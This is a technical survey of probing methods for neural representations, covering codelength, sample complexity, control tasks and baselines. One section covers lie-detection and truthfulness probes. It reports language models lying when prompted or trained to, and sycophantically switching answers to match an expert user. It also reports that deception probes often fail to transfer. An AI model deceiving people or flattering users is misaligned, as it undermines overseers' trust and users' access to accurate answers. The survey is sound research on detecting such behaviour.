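Voita and Titov probed ELMo's layers 1 and 2, which add context to the word vectors, for part of speech. Probe accuracy was higher on layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but higher on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Codelength was always shorter for layer 1, at about 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2.

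They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. On layer 0 the probe scored 96.3% on these random tags and 93.7% on the real parts of speech. Accuracy can be higher on the random tags because they depend only on the word, while the real tags can depend on the sentence, which layer 0 ignores. But the random tags had a codelength of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe needed far more examples to learn arbitrary tags than to learn parts of speech, which the vectors already reflect. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their codelength was never shorter.

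The variational code showed the same difference in the probe's size. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On ELMo's layer 1, training kept 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov also argue that accuracy barely separates trained encoders from random ones. In another part-of-speech test, they randomized all of ELMo's weights above layer 0. The probe's accuracy on layer 1 fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, and the codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The difference in accuracy is larger than it seems, because the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%. Codelength has a stronger advantage over accuracy when final scores are tied or depend on the seed.

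Their claim that codelength needs no search for probe settings also has limits. Their rankings held across ten probe designs, but all ten were neural networks with one or two hidden layers. A linear probe can have a very different learning curve. Codelength also depends on the order of the examples, and Whitney and colleagues warn that this can make it vary a lot on small datasets. They average over many samples of the data to remove this variation.

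### The curve of loss against data

Codelength also depends on the size of the dataset. If the invented example continued for another 9,000 labels, each taking 0.1 bits to encode, the totals would be 1,200 bits for A and 1,355 for B, and the compression ratios would be 8.3 and 7.4. B would still need 155 more bits than A, but the difference would look minor. If the dataset had ended after 200 labels, the ratios would have been 1.25 and 1.03.

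Whitney and colleagues plot this dependence as a curve. The horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples, n, and the vertical axis is L(n), the average loss on new data of probes trained on many possible samples of n examples. Each common measure is a point or an area on this plot.

| Measure | What it is on the plot |
|---|---|
| Validation loss (or accuracy) | the height of the curve at the chosen n |
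| Mutual information | the height the curve approaches with unlimited data and a strong enough probe; lower means more information |
| Codelength | the area under the curve from 0 to n |

With a restricted probe family, the height at unlimited data gives V-information instead of mutual information.

If the curves of two representations cross, which one performs better depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which each input x is a string of d random bits. The label is the parity of a fixed, hidden subset of these bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label itself, flipped with probability α, and the other is the raw string x.

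A probe on the noisy label can copy it and be right with probability 1 − α after almost no training, but it can never do better. A probe on the raw string must first learn which positions count. Each labelled example gives one equation about the hidden selection, and after d independent equations the probe can find the selection by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, and make no further mistakes.

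Suppose that d = 50 and α = 0.1. A probe on the noisy label is 90% accurate from the start and always needs about 0.47 bits per label. A probe on the raw string needs about 1 bit per label until it has enough equations to solve the puzzle, then none, so its codelength levels off at 50 bits. With 30 labels, the noisy label gives higher accuracy and a shorter codelength. With 1,000, the raw string does better on both measures, with a codelength of 50 bits against 469. With 60, accuracy and codelength rank the two differently. The probe on the raw string has almost certainly solved the puzzle and is more accurate, but its codelength is 50 bits against 28. Its codelength becomes the shorter of the two only after about 107 labels, because it includes the bits used to encode the early labels, which the probe could only guess.

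The reversal also depends on the probe. Logistic regression gains nothing from the raw string, however much data it has, for the same reason it gained nothing on XOR, which is two-bit parity. A company with a linear reader should therefore take the noisy label at any dataset size.

Curves cross on real data too. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The representations were the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs from CIFAR-10, and the eight-number code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The losses and codelengths below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

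| | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength with 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength with 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder is best by both measures. With 31,936, it has the highest loss, but its codelength is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels because its loss was lower when there were few labels.

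When ELMo's layers are probed for part of speech with 461 labelled examples, layer 0, which doesn't use context, has the shortest codelength. With about 475,000 examples, it has by far the longest. Someone who used a few hundred examples to predict the performance of a large system would have picked the wrong layer.

### Fixing the target loss first

With 60 labels, none of the three MNIST representations gives good predictions, but accuracy and codelength still rank them. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε, then measuring how hard it is to reach.

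Their simpler measure is ε sample complexity, the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target:

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

On the plot, this is the point where the curve falls to height ε. The target can also be an accuracy, such as 95%.

The other measure is surplus description length, the area between the curve and that line:

surplus description length = Σ over n of max(0, L(n) − ε)

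It counts only the part of each loss above the target, so it stops growing once the probe reaches that target. In the invented example with A and B, let the target ε be 0.1 bits. The blocks then contribute 90, 50, 60 and 0 bits for A, a total of 200, and 90, 85, 180 and 0 bits for B, a total of 355. Adding another 9,000 labels with a loss of 0.1 bits each changes neither total.

The ε sample complexity is 500 for both, because both probes reach 0.1 only with 500 labels. With a target of 0.3, it would be 200 for A and 500 for B. Sample complexity depends on a single crossing point and on how finely the researcher has sampled the curve, while the surplus uses all of the curve above the target.

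To reach a target of 0.1 nats on MNIST, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels and the raw pixels needed 31,936. The autoencoder had not reached the target with 31,936 labels, so its result is "more than 31,936". With 60 labels, the result is "more than 60" for all three, so the researcher needs to collect more data before choosing. For ELMo, with the same target, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 did not reach the target.

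These measures take little compute because only the probe needs retraining. Between 10 and 20 points on the curve were enough in these experiments, and the ELMo comparison took about an hour on one graphics processor.

The ranking still depends on the chosen target. In the parity example, the noisy label ranks higher at a target of 0.5 bits, because it reaches that target after a handful of examples, while the raw string needs about 50. At 0.1 bits the raw string ranks higher, because the noisy label can never reach the target. But the company can state and defend the level of performance it requires, whereas the size of a probing dataset is often an accident. Whitney and colleagues suggest taking the target, ε, from the system's specification or, for research benchmarks, training a large model on the raw data and using its loss, which guarantees that the target is achievable.

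*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) objects that surplus description length needs practically unlimited data and, as the paper writes the formula, subtracts the best achievable loss, which may be unknown. Excess description length instead subtracts the test loss that the trained predictor reached. This works for any dataset, but a low score can be misleading. If a representation is useless, the loss hardly falls, so there is little excess above the final loss and the score can look excellent. Researchers who use this measure to compare representations should always report the final loss as well.

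### Bayesian measures

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Cotterell, treats the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in the agent's loss when it sees the representation R:

I(R → Z | N examples) = loss without R − loss with R

Both losses are averages over the true data distribution. Unlike V-information, this measure can be negative, because it compares predictors trained on N examples rather than the best possible ones.

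Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent wrongly believes that they tend to match. The agent has to predict the second coin. Without seeing the first, it gives heads a probability of one half and loses 1 bit. After seeing the first, it gives a match a probability of two thirds. It loses 0.58 bits when the coins match and 1.58 bits when they don't, and each happens half the time, so its average loss is 1.08 bits. Seeing the first coin therefore raises its average loss by 0.08 bits.

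The same thing happens with real representations. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words, using 50 dataset sizes that ranged from a single example to a whole collection of parsed sentences. With little English data, FastText's vectors gave positive information, while the vectors from BERT and its relatives gave negative information, meaning that a probe would have done better by ignoring them and using only the frequency of each label. The paper's explanation is that a probe with a weak prior can overfit a few examples when the vectors have many dimensions. As the data grow, the Bayesian measure approaches V-information.

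Pimentel and Cotterell also dispute Whitney and colleagues' claim that surplus description length is bounded. They argue that learning the exact value of a continuous weight takes infinitely many bits, so the surplus grows without limit. This happens with typical probes if the target loss ε is the best achievable loss, because the excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite. If ε is slightly higher than the best achievable loss, the probe reaches it after finitely many examples and the surplus stops growing. The surplus is also finite in the parity example, even with a target of zero, because the probe has to learn only 50 yes-or-no choices.

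Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the Bayesian model evidence. This is the probability that the labels would have had before training, averaged over all the probes that the prior allows:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | probe's outputs) p(probe's outputs | representations, prior) d(outputs)

If the probe is too simple, none of its versions gives the labels a high probability. If it is too flexible, it spreads its probability over so many possible labellings that the actual one gets little. The evidence is therefore highest for the simplest probe that explains the labels well. The evidence also gives a codelength, since −log₂ of it is the number of bits Alice would need to send Bob the labels if they both updated a Bayesian probe after every label.

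Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation separately, from linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, and compare the resulting evidence. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pretrained ones. FastText beat multilingual BERT on tense. It also won all the word-level tasks in Turkish, which builds words from many endings. The researchers think fastText suits Turkish because it builds its vectors from pieces of words. BERT was better at grammatical case in every other language and at the relations between words.

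They also found that a linear probe can be too complex. On BERT's vectors for German, linear probes for part of speech overfitted unless training penalised large weights. But for most of the tasks on words and their relations, a probe with a hidden layer had the highest evidence.

Comparing representations using the best probe for each is fair if the company can still choose its classifier. If it has already settled on a linear classifier, it should compute the evidence for linear probes alone.

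### Choosing a measure

For a task with few labels, the company should measure the loss at the number of labels it will have. If the sorter will learn from 300 messages, the probe should learn from 300 sentences, even if the company has 100,000 with tense labels from a parser. The company should average the result over many random samples of that size. It should also train a baseline without the representation, because the Bayesian measure shows that a large vector can make results worse. Codelength up to 300 labels is better if the sorter has to work while labels are still coming in, since mistakes along the way then matter too. If there are too few labels to set some aside for testing, the company can compute the model evidence from all of them.

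With many labels, representations should be compared at the right-hand end of the curve, where the probe has the most training data. Codelength would also penalise a representation for performing poorly with few labels, which no longer matters. Whitney and colleagues suggest that mutual information may be appropriate if data are unlimited and free, but it never ranks an encoder above the raw input. A more useful measure is the loss of a probe that resembles the planned downstream model, trained on as much data as possible. This loss can also distinguish representations whose accuracies have all reached the maximum.

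If the sorter must meet a set error rate, ε sample complexity can be used to compare the encoders by labelling cost. Suppose the probe reaches 95% accuracy with 2,000 labels on one encoder and 8,000 on another, and each label costs 10 cents. If the reader learns at the same rate as the probe, the first encoder saves the company 600 dollars in labelling, which it can compare with any difference in the cost of running the two encoders.

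## Checking that a high score is due to the representation

When estimating labelling costs, the company assumes that the probe's accuracy comes from the encoder's representation. A probe can also score well because it has memorised individual words, because the labels can be predicted from the plain text alone, because a small sample produced a high score by chance, or because it has learned another property that correlates with the labels.

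### Memorised words

A probe for parts of speech can score well by memorising a tag for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it recognises the vector for "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. Their control task is the random tagging that Voita and Titov later reused, in which each word keeps one random part-of-speech tag in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew the 45 possible tags with roughly their real frequencies. Apart from lucky guesses, a probe can only be right about words that occurred in its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results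 for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, vector first reduced to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it is much better at memorising an arbitrary list. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help. Selectivity was 4.1 with 40% dropout. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6.

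The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The network often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected separately that the word looks plural and that it is a name, then combined the two itself, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Selectivity thus penalises a probe for doing well at a task that a capable learner should do well at. The problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose probe works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the random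 tags, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only be due to the probe. The labels are random, but they depend on the word, so a representation that encodes the word can help the probe predict them. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this doubt. The same linear probe scores 71.2% on random labels with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second, so selectivity partly measures how easily a probe can identify the word from the vector.

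The accuracy of a forecast depends on whether memorising will still work downstream. If the company's reader has a thousand hidden units, it will memorise words too, and the forecast will hold while customers keep using the same words but fail on new ones. A more direct check is therefore to use different words in the training and test sets, as Conneau and colleagues did with verb forms. Memorising then can't raise the probe's test score, so there is no need to penalise the probe for its capacity.

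A probe can recognise statements as well as words. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie-detection probes for four language models, with roughly 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts per model across the training and test sets. The transcripts covered only about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts each. The researchers split the data by statement because a random split would have put transcripts about the same statement in both sets.

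A control task is still useful when such a split is impossible. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among the states at each position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

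### Answers that the input gives away

Even when a probe memorises nothing, the encoder's training may contribute little to its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the output predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 for the random network, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the trained layer rely less on recognising words and must be getting the tags from something else.

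A simple comparison with a baseline can't separate these two sources, because it subtracts one total from another. Conditional probing, which the discussion of layers introduced, was Hewitt and colleagues' answer to this problem. Write B for the baseline vector, such as the context-free word vector, and R for the representation. The usual comparison is

baselined score = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

where Perf is the performance of a probe trained on the vector in brackets. The conditional score is

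conditional score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The 0 is a vector of zeros, which keeps the input the same length. If Perf is the negative of the average log loss, the conditional score estimates a conditional form of V-information:

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

An invented example shows the difference between baselined and conditional scores. Suppose that every word is a noun or a verb, equally often. For 80% of word occurrences, the word itself determines which. The other 20% could be either with equal probability. The word alone provides 0.8 of the 1 bit needed. Now take a representation that marks the answer for the ambiguous occurrences and is blank for all others. It provides 0.2 bits. Its baselined score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, which is negative even though the representation provides information that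 the word lacks. Together, the word and the representation provide the full 1 bit, so the conditional score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits, the amount the representation adds to the word.

Conditioning on the word made the clearest difference for parts of speech in RoBERTa, the case described earlier. It also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but changed nothing for named entities or sentiment. So the correction matters most for properties that a word's identity largely determines.

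The baseline doesn't have to come from a neural network at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, went back to four well-known studies that had used probes to claim that language models represent places, an Othello board, truth, or facts about the user. For each one, Garg trained ordinary classifiers or regressions on simple descriptions of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. Garg calls the resulting score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

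(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | below the floor |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
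| User's level of education | 0.97 | 0.96 | below the floor |

The scores are R² for coordinates and accuracy for the rest. The New York score may come from borough names and numbers in the place names. The Othello floor is the accuracy of a classifier that uses who placed each disc but doesn't compute which discs were flipped by later moves. The linear black-and-white probe scores below this floor, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network tracks the board. The mine-and-theirs probe scores far above it. The education data were conversations in which language models played users with a given background, and the wording made that background obvious.

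Garg's percentages are approximate because a better text classifier would raise the floor and the ceiling is known only for Othello. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 elsewhere, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the floor and the probe.

A probe that scores no higher than the baseline can still forecast accuracy correctly. The downstream model may well predict education with 96% accuracy from the encoder's vectors. But the company could get the same accuracy from word counts, so the score is no reason to pay for the encoder.

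### Too few examples

If the company compares two encoders on a few hundred test sentences, the difference may be noise. The standard check for two probes tested on the same sentences is McNemar's test, which looks only at the sentences where one probe is right and the other is wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of test sentences that only the first probe gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that the first probe is 3 points more accurate and that exactly one of the two is right on 15% of sentences. With 300 test sentences, b is 27 and c is 18, so χ² is 81/45 = 1.8, which is not significant. With 1,000, the same 3-point lead gives a χ² of 900/150 = 6, which is significant.

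Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated how much data such comparisons need. They repeatedly drew subsets of a large dataset, ran McNemar's test on each, and calculated the test's power, which is the share of subsets where it found the difference. Researchers usually want a power of at least 0.8. One comparison, close to the company's problem, used linear probes to predict tense from BERT and from averaged GloVe vectors, which are fixed for each word. BERT was ahead by about 3 points in most runs. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this difference reliably, but 4,096 was enough.

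They also propose a way to estimate how many training examples are needed. The researcher runs a small pilot study, takes half the difference between the two scores, and uses a theorem to calculate how many training examples will keep the error below that value. For BERT and GloVe, the estimate ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the size of the pilot, although 16,384 were enough in practice.

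Zhu and colleagues also appear to have misapplied the theorem, which depends on how many different probes the training could produce. For D + 1 weights that can each take 2³² values, there are (2³²)^(D + 1) combinations, but they use 2³² × (D + 1). With 65,536 training examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, their count gives a margin of error of 0.039. The full count gives about 1.7, which guarantees nothing, since two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. The simulations are the part to copy because they don't rely on the theorem.

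More data don't always settle a comparison between probes. Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a small neural network at detecting swapped words from BERT's vectors, and couldn't tell them apart even with 16,384 test examples. They call such a comparison "collapsed" and advise checking for this by repeating the pilot on several subsets of the data or by rotating which sixth is used as the test set.

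It also helps to train each probe several times with different random seeds. McNemar's test treats the two trained probes as fixed, so it can't show whether another seed would have reversed the result, as happened with ELMo's layers in Voita and Titov's experiment. When examples come in groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of examples. The lie detectors' test sets held about 1,500 transcripts each, but these covered only about 135 statements.

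### Labels that travel with another property

Probing data can pass every check so far and still have labels that fit two properties almost equally well. On Conneau and colleagues' sentences, a probe that detects only the most common tense in each sentence would score about 95% on "main verb tense". The two tenses differ in only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences, so only those can show which one a probe has learned.

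Research on truthfulness probes has produced many such cases. These probes are meant to predict from a language model's representations whether a statement is true, or whether the model is lying. They could flag false outputs, but only if they work on statements unlike those in their training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated versions of the same statements. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they argued that existing probes were unlikely to measure what a model believes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined this failure layer by layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost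 always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains this with two directions in the space of representations. The general direction points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe responds to the general direction with strength g and to the other with strength p, its score is, apart from a constant,

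score = t (g + n p)

The score on affirmative statements is t(g + p), so a probe does well as long as g + p is large, and training on these statements alone does not favor g over p. On negated statements the score is t(g − p), so every answer is reversed if p is larger than g. The paper recommends training on both kinds of statement, which forces g to be larger than p.

Garg's text classifiers show that wording alone can produce a similar reversal. A classifier given only the wording is 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another. Applied unchanged to statements that one number is *smaller* than another, it gets 0%, because every cue now means the opposite. On the same transfer, the published truth probe for Llama-2-13B got 7% and the one for Llama-2-70B got 55%. But when researchers trained the probes on both sets of statements and tested them on statements about Spanish–English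 translations, both models' probes reached 97%, while the text classifier was at chance. This is good evidence that these probes had learned something beyond the wording.

A text baseline on the original data isn't enough to catch the problem. Garg's classifier did no better than chance at predicting the truth of "this city is in that country" statements from their wording. Yet the published 70B probe trained on these statements was only 37% accurate on their negations. The probe may have learned whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth in the original statements but is the opposite of truth in the negated ones.

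#### How far truthfulness probes transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using four models and ten datasets. The probes did much better when they read the vector at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. For one model, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.74 at the last token to 0.92. But the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than simple measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

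*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that probes transferred among three factual question sets but generally not to other tasks. The paper calls most pairs of probes nearly orthogonal, but its criterion is a cosine below 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history. But it used only 12 facts per subject, all in the same format, so a probe relying on a cue from the format would have transferred just as well.

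*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. They wrote or adapted statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying.

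One of these was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user with an impressive biography had named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they counted a true statement as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. This result is a weaker objection to truth probes, because a probe that tracked truth perfectly would necessarily get these labels wrong. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss, although a model might also change its answer because the expert's opinion is evidence.

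A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The representation may therefore contain a general signal of truth, even though the narrowly trained probes failed to transfer. On a narrow training set, a probe can do just as well with a local signal as with the general one.

Further training of the model can also affect transfer, so a probe result for one version of an encoder may not hold for the next. Probes trained on factual statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

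Ying and colleagues can predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity of two probes' weights, if they weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weights w_A and w_B and a test-data covariance matrix Σ, this similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it's not surprising that it works. It also requires a probe trained on the new domain, and anyone who has the labels to train one can use them to test the old probe directly.

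Lies that a model was trained to tell are a harder test for detectors than lies that a prompt asks for. In *Did you lie?*, an AI Security Institute study, Cooney (2026) found that many existing models built for such tests didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, so earlier results, good or bad, are hard to interpret. Across 31 models, four kinds of detector got better at catching prompted lies as the models became more capable. But both kinds of activation probe did much worse on new models that were trained to lie and whose beliefs had been verified. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

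Some probes fail only because they were trained on the wrong examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In one part, built from hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. The information was therefore extractable, but probes trained on other data hadn't learned to extract it.

The best remedy is to break the unwanted link in the training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In some of them, the model's lies were in its own words, which a probe could have used as a shortcut, so the researchers added transcripts that the model hadn't written. Repairing the probe afterwards is harder. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tried to restrict a deception probe to the directions that transfer to new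 data. Rankings computed from the old or the new data failed to identify these directions, and a language model acting as judge only partly succeeded.

#### When the new data are harder

A lower score on new data doesn't always mean that the probe learned the wrong property. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible score from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before (78% and 82%). The reader will still get the lower score, but a different encoder could do little to raise it.

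The encoder may also lack the necessary knowledge. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training text is public. Without examples in the prompt, linear probes scored between 71 and 83 on questions about facts in that text, and between 51 and 64 on questions about later events. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers removed every later question that any of the three models ever answered correctly.

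### A checklist

1. Find out what recurs in the data (words, statements, customers, conversations) and split the data so that nothing recurs on both sides.
2. If that's impossible, train a second probe on random labels tied to the recurring item. Report both accuracies as well as the difference.
3. Score the majority answer, a classifier on the plain text, and the same encoder with random weights.
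4. If the reader will also receive the plain words, use the conditional score.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds, and test on enough independent groups to detect a difference of the size that matters.
6. Write down what else goes along with the labels, then collect examples in which the two come apart. For tense, these are sentences whose main verb differs from the rest.
7. Test the probe unchanged on labelled examples from the downstream task. Then train a new probe on some of those examples and test it on the others.

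If the old probe fails on the task's examples but the new one succeeds, the company should withdraw its forecast for any reader trained on the original data. It can keep the forecast for a reader trained on the company's own messages. If the new probe does no better than the plain-text classifier, the company should also withdraw its forecast that this encoder will help that reader with tense, provided there is enough data to detect a difference and the accompanying properties have been separated from the labels.

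## What a low score shows, and how to test whether information has been removed

Suppose the company's tense probe scores 53% on a new encoder, where guessing scores 50%. The encoder may still preserve tense. The score shows only that one probe family failed to extract it with this many training sentences and this choice of layer and pooling.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's full set of token vectors determines the input text, so the information is almost certainly still there after a low score. The company should therefore find out what would make tense extractable, and whether its planned reader could extract it that way.

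### What to try after a low score

The company can check two things without collecting new data. The first is the margin of error. With 1,000 test sentences, it is about 3 points either way, so a score of 53% is compatible with both guessing and a true accuracy of 56%. The second is the probe's score on its own training sentences. If that score is high, the probe has overfitted and more data may help. If it is also low, more data probably won't help, and the company can skip the first step below.

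1. **More data.** Plot the loss against the number of labels. If the curve is still falling at the right-hand end, the low score partly reflects a shortage of labels.
2. **Other layers.** An intermediate layer may succeed where the last one fails.
3. **Token-level input.** Averaging may have diluted the main verb's vector. Train a probe on that vector alone, or use an attention probe.
4. **A stronger probe.** Lee and colleagues describe recurrent networks that represent a token's position in concentric shells, like an onion. If the vectors in each shell point in all directions, every shell has the same average and a linear probe finds nothing, but a small neural network can measure the distance from the centre. A stronger probe also memorises more easily, so it needs the checks for high scores.
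5. **Brief fine-tuning.** Train the encoder itself on tense for a few hundred steps, then do the same with a copy that starts from random weights. Success alone shows only that the network can learn tense. If the pretrained encoder learns much faster, its pretraining left something useful for the task.

A success at any step changes the forecast only for downstream models that can do what the probe did at that step. If token-level input solves the problem, the company can change the pooling and keep the encoder.

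Sometimes every step fails because the model never learned the property. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. Unlike tense, a chief executive's name isn't in the input, so the model can represent it only if it learned the name beforehand.

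### An adversary that reached chance too easily

Wrongly concluding that tense is absent may lead the company to reject a good encoder. The same mistake is more serious when the aim is to remove information. Suppose the company wants to give its message vectors to a contractor without revealing the customers' gender. It could use concept erasure, which alters the vectors so that a stated probe family can no longer predict gender. The usual evidence that erasure worked is a low probe score.

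Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading that evidence can be. They trained a small recurrent encoder to classify tweets as positive or negative while trying to keep the author's race out of its vectors. (The race labels were predicted from the author's location and wording.) They used adversarial training, in which a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict race from the vector, and the encoder receives the adversary's gradient with the sign reversed. Training therefore improves the adversary while changing the encoder to make the adversary's task harder.

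After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, which reached 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the encoder, it reached 59.7%.

The result was similar for other tasks and attributes. The mention task in the table is to predict whether a tweet addresses another user. In all four cases, the adversary itself scored around 50%.

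| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points above chance. A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, so the adversary never finishes learning. The new classifier trains on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could also recover the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, which rules out the explanation that the encoder had removed race only from those tweets.

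Stronger adversaries didn't reliably solve the problem. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but a larger single adversary made the problem slightly worse, and with ten adversaries the encoder failed to learn its main task.

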